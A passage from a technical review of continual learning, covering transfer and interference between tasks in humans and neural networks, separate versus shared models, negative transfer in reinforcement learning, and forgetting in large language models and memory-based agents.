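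Kawamoto and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about adapters, using seven pretrained models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. For the same task, adapters from different models had an average similarity of only 0.0002. One reason may be that the same features can occupy different positions in different networks. Swapping two units in an attention head, along with their connections, changes where their weights sit in the weight matrices but doesn't change the network's output. Two models could therefore learn the same feature and still need adapters that point in different directions.

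Each model benefited almost entirely from the adapter trained on it. When Kawamoto and colleagues summed all seven adapters for a task and gave the sum to every model, average accuracy was 90.1%, almost the same as the 90.3% with each model's own adapter. When they left a model's own adapter out of the sum, accuracy was 59.9%, no better than with no adapter.

Low similarity between adapters for one model is weaker evidence against a shared subspace. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular but lie in the same plane, so a library of two directions can represent both exactly. In *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026), two separately trained adapters for school maths problems also had almost no similarity. A penalty during training then pushed them into a shared subspace, so a penalty like this may create common directions where ordinary training doesn't.

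For now, a library of adapters works only with the pretrained model it was built on. Share can't combine adapters from different pretrained models, so replacing the model means building a new library.

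## When does sharing help, and when does it harm?

Researchers can test when sharing itself makes a difference by varying only how closely two tasks are related, or by comparing shared features with separate models. The clearest recent experiment on relatedness tested people as well as networks.

### Plants on a ring

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) taught people where imaginary plants grow in summer and in winter on a planet shown as a ring. In task A, all six plants moved by the same angle from summer to winter, for example 120° clockwise, so anyone who worked out this rule could find a plant's winter location from its summer one. On each turn, the person set a dial to a plant's summer location, saw the correct answer, and then did the same for winter. For one plant, the researchers never showed the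 winter answer, to test whether people could apply the rule to it.

Task B had six new plants, and nobody told the participants that a new task had begun. The rule stayed the same for 103 people, changed by 30° for 101 (the Near group), and changed by 180° for another 101 (the Far group). Everyone then returned to the plants of task A, this time with feedback only on the summer locations.

Each person had a matched network that received the same plants, rules and order of trials, repeated 100 times because networks learn more slowly than people. The networks were linear, with one input for each of the 12 plants, one hidden layer of 50 units, and four outputs for the coordinates of the summer and winter locations.

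Holton and colleagues scored each answer as 1 minus its error divided by 180°, so a perfect answer scores 1, an answer on the opposite side of the ring scores 0, and guessing averages 0.5. They measured transfer as the change in winter accuracy from the last round of task A to the first round of task B. This measures performance at the start of task B, not how well people eventually learned it.

Both people and networks transferred better when the old and new rules were more similar. Among the networks, accuracy fell by 0.94 more in the Far group than in the group whose rule stayed the same, which is close to the largest difference possible. The networks were applying the old rule to the new plants, which in the Far group put their answers on the wrong side of the ring. Among people, the difference between the two groups was smaller, about 0.24. Their first answers in the Far group were widely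 scattered, as if they had dropped the old rule and started again.

Similar rules also caused more interference, which Holton and colleagues measured as the probability of using task B's rule on task A's plants. The Near networks used the wrong rule every time, and the Far networks never did. Among people, the probability was about 0.2 higher in the Near group than the Far group (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.31). The difference appeared in both the first sample and a replication, and the researchers had preregistered both hypotheses.

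The interference result leaves out people who never learned task B's rule, 21 in the Near group and 7 in the Far group. Excluding them is reasonable, since a rule they hadn't learned could hardly interfere, but it makes the Near group look more prone to interference than it was as a whole. The measure also counts only how often people used the wrong rule, not how much accuracy they lost by doing so. In the Near group, the wrong rule gives an answer that is only 30° off, which still scores 0.83. Someone in the Far group who uses the wrong rule one time in ten loses as much accuracy as someone in the Near group who uses it six times in ten. The result therefore shows that people confuse similar rules more often, but similar rules don't necessarily reduce accuracy more overall.

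### Why a small change overwrites the old rule

Every plant has its own input, so learning about a new plant doesn't change the old plants' input weights. But all the plants share the second layer, which turns hidden activity into locations. This layer works like a library, and a plant's hidden activity like its coefficients. Training on task B causes interference because it changes the library while the old plants' coefficients stay the same.

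The geometry of the outputs explains why the size of the rule change matters so much. If we write a plant's summer location as an arrow u from the centre of the ring, the correct output is the pair (u, R·u), where R turns the arrow by the rule's angle. The correct outputs for all plants that follow one rule lie in a single plane in the four-dimensional output space. If two rules differ by an angle δ, the angle between their planes is δ/2.

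| Change of rule | Angle between the correct output planes | Angle between the tasks' hidden subspaces after training |
|---|---|---|
| Same (0°) | 0° | 0° |
| Near (30°) | 15° | 0° |
| Far (180°) | 90° | 90° |

In the Near group, the old plane almost fits the new plants. The network places them in that plane and then turns the whole plane by the remaining 15°. This takes little training, but it also turns the old plants' winter locations. The two tasks end up sharing a hidden subspace that stores only the newer rule.

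In the Far group, the old plane doesn't help the networks learn task B, because feedback about summer pushes a new plant's hidden activity in one direction within it and feedback about winter pushes it in exactly the opposite direction. This probably explains why the networks' error on task B stayed level for a while before it fell, much as it had when they first learned task A. The networks then learned the new rule in separate directions, which doubled the number of dimensions in their hidden activity and left the old plane intact.

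### Lumpers and splitters

The 80 people in the Near group fell into two distinct sets. At the retest, 38 mostly used task B's rule, and the other 42 went back to task A's rule. Holton and colleagues call the first set lumpers and the second splitters. Interference defines the two sets, so only the remaining measures can show whether lumpers and splitters learned differently.

The researchers compared them with "rich" networks, which start with small weights and reshape their features to fit the task, and "lazy" networks, which start with large random weights and mostly keep their initial features. Graldi and colleagues varied much the same property in their image networks.

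| | Splitters | Lumpers | Lazy networks | Rich networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy at the start of task B | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.43 | −0.17 |
| Accuracy on the plant with no winter feedback | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy on summer locations | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Correctly recalling which task a plant came from | 90% | 76% | – | – |
| Probability of using the wrong rule at retest | low | high | 0.20 | 1.00 |
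| Angle between the tasks' hidden subspaces | – | – | 75° | 0.5° |

Lumpers were better at applying the rule to new plants, both within task A and at the start of task B. But they were worse at remembering individual summer locations, which cannot be worked out from a rule, and at recalling when they had first seen a plant, so it is unlikely that they were just trying harder. The splitters seem to have relied more on memorising each plant.

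Both kinds of network learned both tasks almost perfectly, so their training scores alone would not have revealed the difference. How much a network shares between two tasks therefore depends on its starting weights as well as on how the tasks are related. For people, it presumably also depends on how they approach the problem.

Holton and colleagues also tried networks with replay, elastic weight consolidation or separate modules, but lazy networks matched the splitters best. They caution that nothing in the brain corresponds directly to the size of a network's starting weights, and that they have no recordings of how people represented the two tasks. It's also unknown whether a lumper in this task would be a lumper in another.

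### One task at a time

An earlier experiment suggested that people and networks differ much more. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (2018), Flesch and colleagues had people sort pictures of trees by trial and error. In one context the right answer depended on how leafy the tree was, and in the other on how many branches it had. Some people practised one rule for a long stretch and then the other, while others practised both mixed together. On a later test that mixed the rules, those who had learned one rule at a time did better. Ordinary networks did better with mixed training, because training on one rule at a time led to catastrophic forgetting.

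The two experiments are compatible. Leafiness and branchiness are unrelated, so the trees resemble the Far condition, in which people also suffered little interference from learning one rule after another. Long practice on a single rule may help people discover it and store it separately from the other. A change of thirty degrees is so small that many people apparently never noticed there were two rules. Flesch and colleagues also found that their networks forgot less after first learning the structure of the tree pictures without labels, so how much even the networks forgot depended on the features they started with.

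Holton's and Hiratani's studies vary different kinds of similarity, so their results may seem to contradict each other. In Hiratani's formulas, the worst case is familiar features with unrelated answers. In Holton's plant experiment, the networks with the least related rules forgot nothing.

Hiratani varies how familiar the inputs are. His network has no hidden layer, so new answers to familiar inputs must overwrite the old ones. In the plant experiment, the inputs of task B are always new, so a network without a hidden layer would show neither transfer nor interference. A hidden layer can represent the new plants with the old features or with separate ones. It reuses the old features when the new rule is nearly the same as the old one, so in the Near condition the same features must produce different answers. In the Far condition, the network uses separate features, which avoids interference.

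If task B had used the same six plants with a rule 180° away, and nothing had signalled the change, the network could not have kept both rules. Dissimilar tasks are therefore safe only if the learner can tell them apart and has spare features for the new one.

### Tasks that compete for one network

In the plant experiment, each learner faced only two tasks. With many tasks, features that suit one group may not suit another, even if the network can train on all of them at once. Ramesh and Chaudhari (2021), in *Model Zoo*, call this task competition and derive a bound that describes it. Suppose one model trains jointly on the k tasks most closely related to task 1, including task 1 itself, with m examples of each. Its extra error on task 1, compared with the best possible model of that size, is at most the sum of two terms:

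- the average extra error on task 1 of the k tasks' own best models
- a term that generally shrinks as the total number of examples, k × m, grows

Adding a closely related task brings more data with little drawback. Adding a distant one raises the first term, and its examples reduce the second term less. A larger network can reduce the first term, because one model can then suit more tasks, but it needs more data to keep the second term small. A linear library has the same kind of balance between noise and missing directions. Because the formula is an upper limit, it shows how competition can do harm but not how often it does.

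Ramesh and Chaudhari looked for competition between tasks in CIFAR-100, which they divided into 20 tasks of related classes. They trained networks jointly on more and more of these tasks and tracked accuracy on a few of them. Accuracy on man-made outdoor things was good with 11 tasks, dropped sharply with the twelfth, recovered with the fourteenth and dropped again with the seventeenth. Each network had the data for all its tasks at once, so these drops came from interference between tasks rather than forgetting.

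The paper's remedy, also called Model Zoo, trains a new small network at each step on the newest task and up to four old ones. It favours the old tasks on which the existing networks do worst, and it never changes a network after training. For each task, it averages the predictions of every network trained on that task, so it must be told which task an input belongs to. In its main form, it also keeps all the old data.

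### How strong are separate models?

The study's least favorable result for other methods came from its simplest baseline, which trains a small separate network for each task. The table shows results on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks when training uses each image only once, a common rule in older tests. GEM and A-GEM store some old examples and use them to prevent harmful updates.

| Method | Total weights (millions) | Accuracy just after learning a task (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
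|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1.6 | 67.8 | 42.4 |
| Progressive network | 23.7 | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| GEM | 1.6 | 67.6 | 61.2 |
| A-GEM | 1.6 | 70.1 | 62.3 |
| Separate small networks | 2.4 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| Separate larger networks | 54.8 | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| Model Zoo, small networks | 2.4 | 71.9 | 73.7 |

The separate small networks beat A-GEM by more than 9 points. Forgetting explains most of that gap. But just after learning a task, before any forgetting, the continual learners were already slightly less accurate than small networks trained on that task alone, so their earlier learning brought no visible benefit.

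Two things weaken this comparison, though. The figures for the other methods come from earlier papers, some of which divided the classes into tasks at random, whereas Ramesh and Chaudhari used consecutive groups. Network size also matters a great deal when training is so short. The larger separate networks reached only 50.4%, below everything except elastic weight consolidation, because one pass through the images wasn't enough to train them. With more passes they reached 91.9%. Much of the small networks' lead may therefore come from learning faster rather than from avoiding interference.

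With full training, separate models are a much harder baseline to beat. The next table compares them with Model Zoo and joint training.

| Final accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100, consecutive classes | CIFAR-100, related classes | MiniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate small networks | 90.2 | 69.1 | 82.5 |
| Model Zoo, small networks, 10% of old data | 89.8 | 77.2 | 84.6 |
| Model Zoo, small networks, all old data | 92.1 | 73.7 | 94.3 |
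| Separate larger networks | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.3 |
| Model Zoo, larger networks, all old data | 95.0 | 84.3 | 96.8 |
| Joint training, one larger network | 95.4 | 83.2 | 90.8 |

Joint training beats separate models in all three columns, so the benefits of sharing data outweigh the competition between tasks on average. On MiniImageNet, Model Zoo beats joint training by 6 points. Averaging many networks doesn't explain this gain, because in a single-pass test on MiniImageNet, Model Zoo reached 81.1%, compared with 67.3% for a very large collection of networks that shared no data between tasks.

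Access to old data explains much more of Model Zoo's lead over separate small networks. With a tenth of that data, the lead shrinks from 12 points to 2 on MiniImageNet and disappears on consecutive CIFAR-100 classes. Much of the gain on these two collections therefore depends on data that a continual learner normally can't keep. On the related classes, however, Model Zoo did better with a tenth of the old data than with all of it.

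The accuracy of separate models can also vary widely between experiments. On CIFAR-100 tasks of related classes, separate models reached 61.0% in Saha and colleagues' study, but 69.1% or 80.7% here, depending on network size. This range of about 20 points is much larger than the gaps of about 1 to 3 points between separate models and either gradient projection memory or ETCL.

### When a fresh start works better

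In supervised learning, training on earlier tasks usually leaves a network with features that are at worst mediocre for the next task, but in reinforcement learning it can prevent the network from learning the next task at all.

*Continual World* (2021) introduced a standard set of tasks for studying this, in which a simulated robot arm learns ten skills in a row, such as using a hammer, turning off a tap and closing a window. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) explains that the designers chose the ten so that forward transfer would vary widely between them. A method that always reuses old skills should therefore do well on some and badly on others. A second version of the underlying tasks corrected faults in the first version's rewards, so scores from the two are hard to compare.

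In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) measured negative transfer on tasks from the same robot simulator. They trained a network to sweep an object into a hole, then to push an object past a wall, then to close a window. Starting from random weights, the network could learn either of the last two tasks easily. After learning to sweep, however, it failed completely at pushing, even though nothing restricted how its weights could change. It then did far better at learning to close the window.

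That last result is hard to explain by loss of plasticity, because a network that had lost its general ability to learn should have failed on the third task as well. Some of the usual signs of lost plasticity were present during the second task, including many dormant units and a low feature rank, but other signs were evidence against it. Four remedies for loss of plasticity didn't solve the problem, and whether the network failed depended on which task had come before.

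Ahn and colleagues then ran 780 experiments with two tasks each, using two common learning algorithms, SAC and PPO. Negative transfer was frequent, and generally worse with PPO. It also depended on which task came first. With SAC, pushing tasks did little harm to the tasks that followed them, but the network often failed to learn pushing tasks when they came second. Sweeping tasks both caused harm and suffered it, while tasks that involved moving a plate mostly did neither. A single number for the similarity of two tasks can't describe this pattern, because it would be the same in both orders.

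The Reset & Distill method trains a network from new random weights on each task, so that network carries over no old features. A second network then learns to imitate it, and keeps the old skills by also rehearsing a small store of actions from earlier tasks. The table gives results for two longer sequences, one chosen for having little negative transfer and the other for having a lot. Each cell lists SAC first and then PPO, and transfer is measured relative to a fresh network.

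| Method | Transfer, easy sequence | Transfer, hard sequence | Forgetting, hard sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.10 / −0.38 | −0.50 / −0.62 | 0.50 / 0.33 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | −0.07 / −0.54 | −0.46 / −0.68 | 0.51 / 0.28 |
| Imitating old behaviour, without resets | −0.06 / −0.43 | −0.51 / −0.61 | 0.01 / 0.04 |
| The same, with a remedy for loss of plasticity (InFeR) | −0.12 / −0.08 | −0.50 / −0.46 | 0.00 / −0.01 |
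| Reset & Distill | 0.00 / 0.03 | −0.04 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.03 |

Preventing forgetting doesn't by itself prevent negative transfer. Imitating old behaviour almost eliminates forgetting, but on the hard sequence negative transfer is as bad as under ordinary training. PPO's lower forgetting under ordinary training isn't an advantage, because its network learned fewer tasks and so had less to forget.

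In another test that bears directly on shared libraries, Ahn and colleagues gave the freshly reset network access to the features of the network that stored the old skills, as an earlier method does. The reset network again struggled to learn the pushing task, although in principle it could have ignored the old features, as a new column in a progressive network can. Merely having those features available was enough to interfere with learning, at least in this one sequence.

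Old features may still be useful for robots despite these results. Ahn and colleagues chose tasks that a fresh network learns almost perfectly in the time allowed, so old features could hardly improve the final score. They also didn't measure how quickly the network learned. Rusu and colleagues used a measure that includes learning speed, and found positive transfer on most of their games. Reset & Distill can't learn faster in this way because it learns each new task from scratch.

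Resetting a network discards everything it has learned, but a milder form of forgetting may often be enough. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found that networks learned most efficiently with some forgetting. Too little slowed their adaptation, and too much made learning unstable.

### Sharing in a factory

Sharing should help more in factories than on laboratory tasks, which often have plenty of data and differ sharply from one another. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that support maintenance decisions at the engineering company Bosch, which put 25 product configurations into production over five years. The models had to make predictions for each new configuration while earlier ones stayed in use, and the machines produced too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain from scratch.

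The study compared continual learning methods with several baselines, including ordinary finetuning and a separate model for each configuration. The continual methods predicted better than the baselines and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to them. This is good evidence that sharing can beat separate models outside the laboratory. Sharing probably helps here because the configurations have much in common and a new one starts with little data of its own. The 40% figure is for the baselines as a group, so the margin over separate models alone may be smaller or larger.

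*Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026), also from Bosch, presents a method for replay without stored data. The method reconstructs old training examples from the network's own weights. It improved results on public image collections and on data from a precision machining process.

In practice, the most important comparison may be with the model already in use. *ContinualDrive* (2026) tested repeated updates to models that plan a car's route through traffic. When the planner controlled a simulated car, its average backward transfer was −0.007, which suggests almost no forgetting. Yet its final score was 0.135 below that of the model before any updates. Nearly all of the loss occurred before the planner finished learning each new group of scenarios, and backward transfer measures only changes after that point.

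Averages can also hide changes in individual cases. In the main experiment, a typical update to one planner changed the outcome in 26–29% of the scenarios outside the group it was learning, but the overall success rate fell by at most 6 percentage points because almost as many scenarios improved as got worse. For a car or a factory, the scenarios that got worse could matter more than the average.

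### The conditions for useful sharing

Transfer requires overlapping features, but the overlap also exposes old tasks to harm. *Frozen in Time* (2026) took a model pretrained on many kinds of physical simulation and finetuned it on the flow around a cylinder. Within five passes through the new data, the model's errors on sound-scattering problems grew to between 4.6 and 14.6 times their earlier size. Errors tended to grow more on old problems whose features were more similar to those for the cylinder. This is only a correlation, but it fits the plant experiment, where the networks forgot a rule only if they reused its features.

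The overlap helps only if the tasks use the features in compatible ways. When the same physics model was later trained on measurements of real flows, it got worse at the cylinder simulations. Adding even a small share of simulated data to this training largely restored its performance. With more than 60% simulated data, it did better on the simulations than a model finetuned on them alone. The two kinds of data were therefore compatible, but training on the measurements alone had not produced features that suited both.

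Sharing helped most when each task had little data, in both the linear models and the CTrL sequences. Bosch's newest configurations probably have little data too, whereas the robot networks trained on each task for three million steps.

Capacity determines how many incompatible tasks a learner can hold, but extra capacity helps only if training uses it. The plant networks had ample room for both rules, with 50 hidden units and only a few dimensions needed for either task. Yet those that started with small weights still overwrote the first rule when the second was similar. Model Zoo makes training use extra capacity by adding a new network at every step, as do the library methods that add a column or module when the old ones fail.

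The order of two tasks can determine whether they help or harm each other. A continual learner can't postpone a task until a more helpful one has come, or use later tasks while learning the current one. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for spotting defects in manufactured goods, tested several task orders and found that performance depended on both the structure of the sequence and the type of detector. A result from a single order is therefore weak evidence about a method. In Ahn and colleagues' experiments, a designer who tested only pushing before other tasks might have concluded that sharing was nearly harmless, but might have abandoned sharing after testing only the reverse order.

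## Does shared structure limit forgetting in large language models?

Developers usually train a large language model in several rounds, first on broad text, then on examples of good answers, then on problems with checkable solutions. Later they may want to add new facts or skills. Every round can change the same weights, and no task has its own readout. Andrew Lampinen points out in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that this approach wouldn't work if each round destroyed most of what the model had learned before.

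One possible reason it works is that the tasks have so much in common. The tasks of split MNIST share little more than pen strokes, and each one adds new answers. Reasoning problems for a language model share a language, an answer format and many steps, such as arithmetic and keeping track of intermediate results. The question also shows which task it belongs to, so the model rarely has to give different answers to the same input, the worst case in Hiratani's model. Single facts share much less that is useful, since knowing who won a golf tournament doesn't help with naming the cat in a television comedy.

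### One reasoning task after another

In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of reasoning tasks using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes five answers to each question, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. The researchers used Qwen3-4B, a text model with 4 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also accepts images.

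The longest sequence has ten algorithmic tasks, in this order: base conversion, binary strings, grid distances, Caesar ciphers, letter-for-digit sums, string pattern matching, measuring water with jugs, matrix rotation, string editing and applying rewriting rules. Another sequence has six algebra tasks, and three more consist of visual puzzles with four possible answers each. Training on each sequence took 500 updates, divided equally among its tasks, and joint training on the same tasks also took 500.

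In the table, forward transfer is the change in accuracy on a task before the model trains on it. The direct gain is the change in accuracy while the model trains on that task.

| Sequence | Accuracy at the start (%) | Forward transfer | Direct gain | Backward transfer | Final accuracy (%) | Joint training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 17.5 | +17.2 | +15.4 | +1.6 | 49.9 | 65.3 |
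| Algebra | 43.2 | +20.3 | +29.1 | −1.1 | 88.2 | 90.0 |
| Visual, quantities | 24.8 | +1.4 | +5.1 | −7.2 | 25.5 | 30.9 |
| Visual, spatial | 24.1 | +7.4 | −2.7 | −1.5 | 26.3 | 31.6 |
| Visual, positions | 28.7 | −8.9 | +15.8 | −4.2 | 34.7 | 35.3 |

The starting accuracy and the three changes add up to the final accuracy. The first task can't have forward transfer and the last can't have backward transfer, so with ten tasks each of these two changes is multiplied by 0.9. For the algorithmic sequence, 17.5 + 0.9 × 17.2 + 15.4 + 0.9 × 1.6 = 49.8, which matches the table apart from rounding.

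Averaged over the five sequences, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by only 2.47 points, but final accuracy was 88% of what joint training reached. On the algorithmic tasks, the model forgot nothing on average but still finished 15 points below joint training, entirely because it learned too little in the first place.

The visual results make the low average less impressive. Guessing gives 25% on these puzzles, which is about where the model started. A loss of a few points is modest only if the model had gained much more than that, and on the quantity puzzles it lost everything it had gained from direct training. The visual test sets are also small, with roughly 150 to 280 questions each, so differences of a few points may be noise.

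### Do the tasks' gradients agree?

Luo and colleagues attribute the low forgetting to "shared reasoning", meaning that training on one task helps the others on average. They state this as an assumption about the gradient inner product:

average of (gi · gk) over pairs of tasks and stages of training ≥ 0

If it holds, a small step on a later task does not harm earlier tasks on average, although particular pairs of tasks can still conflict.

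On the ten algorithmic tasks, the cosine similarity between two tasks' gradients averaged 0.345 and was positive for 82% of the pairs. Between algorithmic and algebra tasks, the average was −0.01, so a small step on one kind of task should neither help nor harm the other.

The assumption doesn't explain what the tasks share. In one jugs problem, the goal is to measure 3 litres using jugs of 10, 11 and 11. Before any training, the model found the best solution but kept rechecking it until it ran out of tokens, so it never gave an answer. After training on jugs it answered correctly, and by the end of the sequence it reached the same answer with half as much text. Luo and colleagues attribute this to shared reasoning. But every task had the same limit of 1,024 tokens, so the model may mainly have learned to stop and answer in time.

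Some of the other results fit this simpler explanation. In a separate test, the untrained model solved none of 64 jugs problems in 16 attempts each, although it could clearly work out at least one. GPT-5.5, a far stronger model, scored 0.8% on the spatial puzzles under the same length limit, well below what guessing would score, presumably because it rarely finished. Some of the 17 points of forward transfer on the algorithmic tasks may come from learning to be brief. Repeating the experiment with a much longer limit would show how much.

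Another problem is that the visual sequences showed the most forgetting, even though all the measured gradient similarities between the visual puzzles were positive, including those between different kinds of puzzle. The assumption covers only small steps, and harm can build up as the weights move. The follow-up measurements also included only the output layer and the last two blocks of the text model, about 5% of its weights. A shared answer format might well affect those layers more than shared reasoning does.

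### Replaying questions instead of answers

Luo and colleagues built a replay method, Continual Prompt Replay (CPR), on their assumption. CPR stores questions from old tasks and replaces up to half of each new batch with them. The current model writes fresh answers to the old questions, and the program marks them as usual. CPR gives priority to questions that the model gets right about half the time, because training has no difference between answers to use when all five are right or all are wrong.

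CPR raised average final accuracy by 6.4 points, to slightly above that of joint training. Better learning of the current task added 4.9 points, and more forward transfer added 2.4. Forgetting got slightly worse, which subtracted 0.9 points, although replay is usually used to reduce it.

On the algorithmic tasks, replay improved accuracy only when the answers were fresh. Accuracy was 49.9% without replay, 47.5% with replayed answers that an earlier version of the model had written, and 63.3% with fresh answers. The amount of replay made little difference, since replacing only 5% of each batch gave 64.5%.

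These results are weaker evidence for shared reasoning than they seem. Luo and colleagues found that mixing old tasks' gradients into the current one raised its cosine similarity with the average of all ten gradients from 0.43 to 0.79. But mixing raises this similarity even if the tasks have nothing in common. With ten unrelated gradients of equal length, the same mixture at the last stage would raise it from 0.32 to 0.60.

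Elastic weight consolidation also did about as well as CPR on text, with 65.0% against CPR's 63.3% on the algorithmic tasks and 89.3% against 90.4% on algebra. CPR's lead comes from the visual puzzles, where scores vary erratically. On the quantity puzzles, changing the optimiser alone gave 42.7%, more than CPR's 37.2%.

### Staying close to the original model

The shared-reasoning assumption is not specific to reinforcement learning, so if related tasks support each other, they should also do so in supervised finetuning, where a model learns from worked examples. However, in *RL's Razor*, Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found a large difference in forgetting between the two methods, which they explain by how far training moves a model's answers from its original ones.

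They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of versions with different settings, so that they could compare reinforcement learning and supervised finetuning at equal performance on the new task. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers. Reinforcement learning left these scores almost unchanged, while supervised finetuning lowered them substantially, most of all after training on maths.

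They measure the distance between two models' answers by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over possible answers of new probability × log(new probability / old probability)

Suppose a model gives a correct answer A 60% of the time, another correct answer B 20% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and reinforces the correct ones, so it might end with A at 75% and B at 25%. If the worked examples always use B, supervised finetuning moves B towards 100%. Both results are perfectly accurate, but the divergence from the original model is 0.22 for reinforcement learning and 1.61 for supervised finetuning. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the perfectly accurate solution closest to the original model.

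To test whether distance matters, they trained a small network to label digits as even or odd, accepting any even digit as a label for an even one, and measured how much it forgot about classifying clothes. The divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods. This figure is for the formula with old and new swapped, which predicted forgetting slightly better than the formula above. The size of the weight changes explained at most 58%, and changes in the features at most 55%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

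Two interventions show that this is more than a correlation. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised finetuning with the correct labels closest to the network's original answers, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. When the labels came from a network already trained with reinforcement learning, the two methods did equally well. They also tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it learns from wrong answers. On the chemistry questions, a version that learned only from the model's own correct answers did about as well, while a method that learned from other models' wrong answers behaved like supervised finetuning.

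Self-distillation applies a similar idea. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes it as a process in which a model first answers with extra information in its prompt, then is trained to give similar answers without it. Because the training targets come from the model itself, they should be closer to its usual answers than text by someone else. If forgetting depends on that distance, self-distillation should cause less of it than training on ordinary worked examples. Lampinen considers self-distillation an effective way to move skills from the prompt into the weights, but doubts that developers could do this for every useful prompt.

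### Telling the two explanations apart

The two explanations differ on which old tasks suffer. Shared structure predicts that some old tasks will improve while others get worse, depending on how well each one's gradient aligns with the new task's. The divergence on the new task can't predict these differences because it is a single number. Researchers could train several models to the same divergence and check whether gradient alignment predicts the remaining differences between old tasks.

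Researchers could also keep the tasks the same and vary the divergence, for example by repeating the algorithmic sequence with correct solutions written by another model. If shared reasoning is enough to prevent forgetting, performance on the old tasks should hold up. If divergence matters, performance should fall as the divergence grows. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the divergence in this way for digits and clothes, but not for a sequence of related reasoning tasks.

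Existing results suggest both explanations are partly right. Staying close to the original model can prevent losses, but it doesn't explain why accuracy on algebra tasks rose by 20 points before the model had trained on them. Shared structure doesn't explain why reinforcement learning preserved unrelated abilities so much better than supervised finetuning on the same questions.

The gradient inner product may connect the two. Ren and colleagues found that the effect of a training step depends on the errors as well as on the overlap between features. A worked example can contain words to which the model assigns very low probability, and these produce large errors that strongly change shared features. The model's own answers contain fewer such words. This remains a conjecture because *RL's Razor* does not establish the mechanism.

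Luo and colleagues penalised divergence from the model as it was before each task. On average, the penalty added 5.4 points to final accuracy by reducing forgetting, but took away 5.0 points by limiting what the model learned from each task. On the algorithmic tasks, it changed backward transfer from +1.6 to −4.0.

### New facts and sparse memory

Learning facts is a harder test, because the facts share parameters but learning one helps little with learning another. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. Each update used up to 64 paraphrases of a single fact. They tested for forgetting with NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions that weren't part of the training. The model's score fell by 89% after full finetuning, 71% with LoRA, and only 11% with their own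 method, sparse memory finetuning, which learned the new facts at least as well.

The method requires a model with a memory layer. Lin and colleagues replaced part of one middle layer with a pool of a million slots, each with a key and a value. For every token, the layer finds the 32 slots whose keys best match the current features and adds up their values:

memory output = s1·v1 + s2·v2 + … + s32·v32

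The layer does this four times in parallel. The values v are a shared library, and the weights s are coefficients that depend on the input. This library is much larger than those in earlier sections, and each input uses a far smaller part of it.

Training then changes only the values of slots that the new fact uses much more than ordinary text does. To find them, Lin and colleagues recorded which slots 1,000 batches of general text had used, and gave each slot a score:

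score = share of the new batch's lookups that use the slot × log(1,001 / (1 + number of general batches that used it))

If all 1,000 general batches used a slot, the logarithm is zero and the slot never changes, however much the new fact relies on it. If only nine used it, the logarithm is about 4.6. Each update changes the 500 slots with the highest scores and freezes everything else.

Even with sparse lookups, changing every slot that a fact used caused severe forgetting, because some of those slots also support grammar or general knowledge. Choosing the most used slots without the logarithm also caused more forgetting. Lin and colleagues estimate that a typical fact is spread over 100 to 500 slots, but for some facts, changing only 25 was enough for the model to answer correctly.

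This explains why a small adapter can cause more forgetting than a large memory. A LoRA adapter has few parameters, but its correction applies to every input, whereas a memory slot affects only the inputs that look it up. Forgetting depends on how many old inputs use the changed parameters. The counts from general text are an easy-to-collect record of this, much as ELLA's table D records which directions matter to a task.

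The result has three limitations. The base model scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions, so large percentage losses are small in absolute terms. The methods used different optimisers, each chosen to suit the method, although sparse memory still forgot less when they all used the same one. The record of general text stays fixed during training, so it doesn't protect newly learned facts from later ones.

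The follow-up *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to existing pretrained models. Forgetting was again minimal, while full finetuning learned little and badly damaged reasoning. A new way of scoring memory slots preserved more when the new data gave only a weak signal, so the best choice of slots depends on the task.

### Does storing knowledge outside the weights avoid the trade-off?

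An agent (a language model that carries out tasks using tools) can also keep its weights fixed and store what it learns as text. New notes can't overwrite old weights, but the model can read only a limited amount at a time, so it must retrieve the right notes. The October survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "functional forgetting" for cases where a stored note becomes useless because newer notes outrank it in the search. Choosing notes is like choosing coefficients for a library, since the wrong choice can make a good library harmful.

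Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, measured this with simulated household tasks. Agents practised instructions such as "put X in Y" and then "put a clean X in Y", storing their experience of 200 attempts at each. Some stored full records of their actions, and others stored general advice drawn from those records. The table shows success rates on the second task, where an agent without memory succeeded 54% of the time.

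| What the agent stored | Experience of the second task only (%) | Experience of both tasks (%) | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full records | 80.5 | 71.0 | −9.5 |
| General advice | 65.5 | 72.0 | +6.5 |

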